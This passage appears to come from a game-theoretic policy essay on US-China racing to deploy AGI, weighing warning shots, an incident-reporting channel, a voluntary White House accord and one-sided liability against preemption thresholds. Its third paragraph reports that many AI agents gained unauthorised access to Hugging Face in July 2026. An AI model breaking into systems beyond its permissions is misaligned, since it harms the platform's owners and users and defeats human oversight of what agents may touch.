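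Lower confidence in alignment could have the same effect. If D stayed at 1,500 but the governments concluded that q could never exceed 0.85, a lone state's best expected payoff would be −56.

Racing is still an equilibrium after the warning shot, so the governments must also come to expect restraint from each other. A public disaster may help, because each government knows that the other has seen it. With q and V at their ceilings and D at 2,500, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 28% likely to deploy. A state that blamed the disaster on its rival's carelessness might instead decide that it had to deploy first, an example of Tan's saviour premium.

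A mild warning shot already occurred in July 2026, when many AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects this and similar breaches to increased pressure from US agencies, including a Federal Trade Commission investigation of leading AI companies. This pressure could eventually change companies' payoffs from unsafe deployment, but it does not change states' payoffs.

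### What governments and companies have put in place

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網).

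In the model, the incident channel would mainly affect p. A government that suffered an unexplained cyberattack could ask its rival about it before concluding that the rival had deployed an AGI. If the answer reduced its estimate of p from 80% to 60%, it would wait instead of deploying. But the rival could lie, and neither side could use the channel to check how close the other is to an AGI. Better testing could raise q for both states, although racing states might respond by deploying sooner.

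Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would reduce the subjugation loss only if it limited what the winner could do to its rival, but human commanders can still use an AGI to dominate another country. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The restrictions might lengthen the American lead, but a longer lead makes deployment safer only if the leader uses it to delay deployment.

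The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes Xi's support for open-source AI and for helping developing countries build their own systems. This is the nearest thing to an offer of prize-sharing. Sharing today's models spreads some of the benefits now, but it doesn't commit China to sharing an AGI later.

The United States has gone further with its own companies, six of which signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by independent board committees. At a 3 December meeting, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord could supply the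 audits that Tan's collateral scheme needs, but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that failed an audit would forfeit nothing under the accord, so C is zero and the preemption threshold does not change.

Baker Botts reports that a federal task force is considering whether existing laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. The task force was created on 4 October and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

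Suppose such liability amounted to 200 in the snapshot and only the American side faced it. The United States would then prefer to follow at any prize below 202. China would no longer need to fear preemption, so it could wait at least until its own break-even threshold of 102 instead of racing at 2. One-sided liability would therefore make the first deployment safer, but China would be the one to deploy first and take the prize. A government that believed this model would have a strong reason to insist that its rival accept the same liability, but neither government can impose it on the other.

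In *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees called for tools to slow development, and these could include the verification that such a deal requires. But according to The Daily Jagran, Trump told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and rejected anything that would control or stifle the technology.
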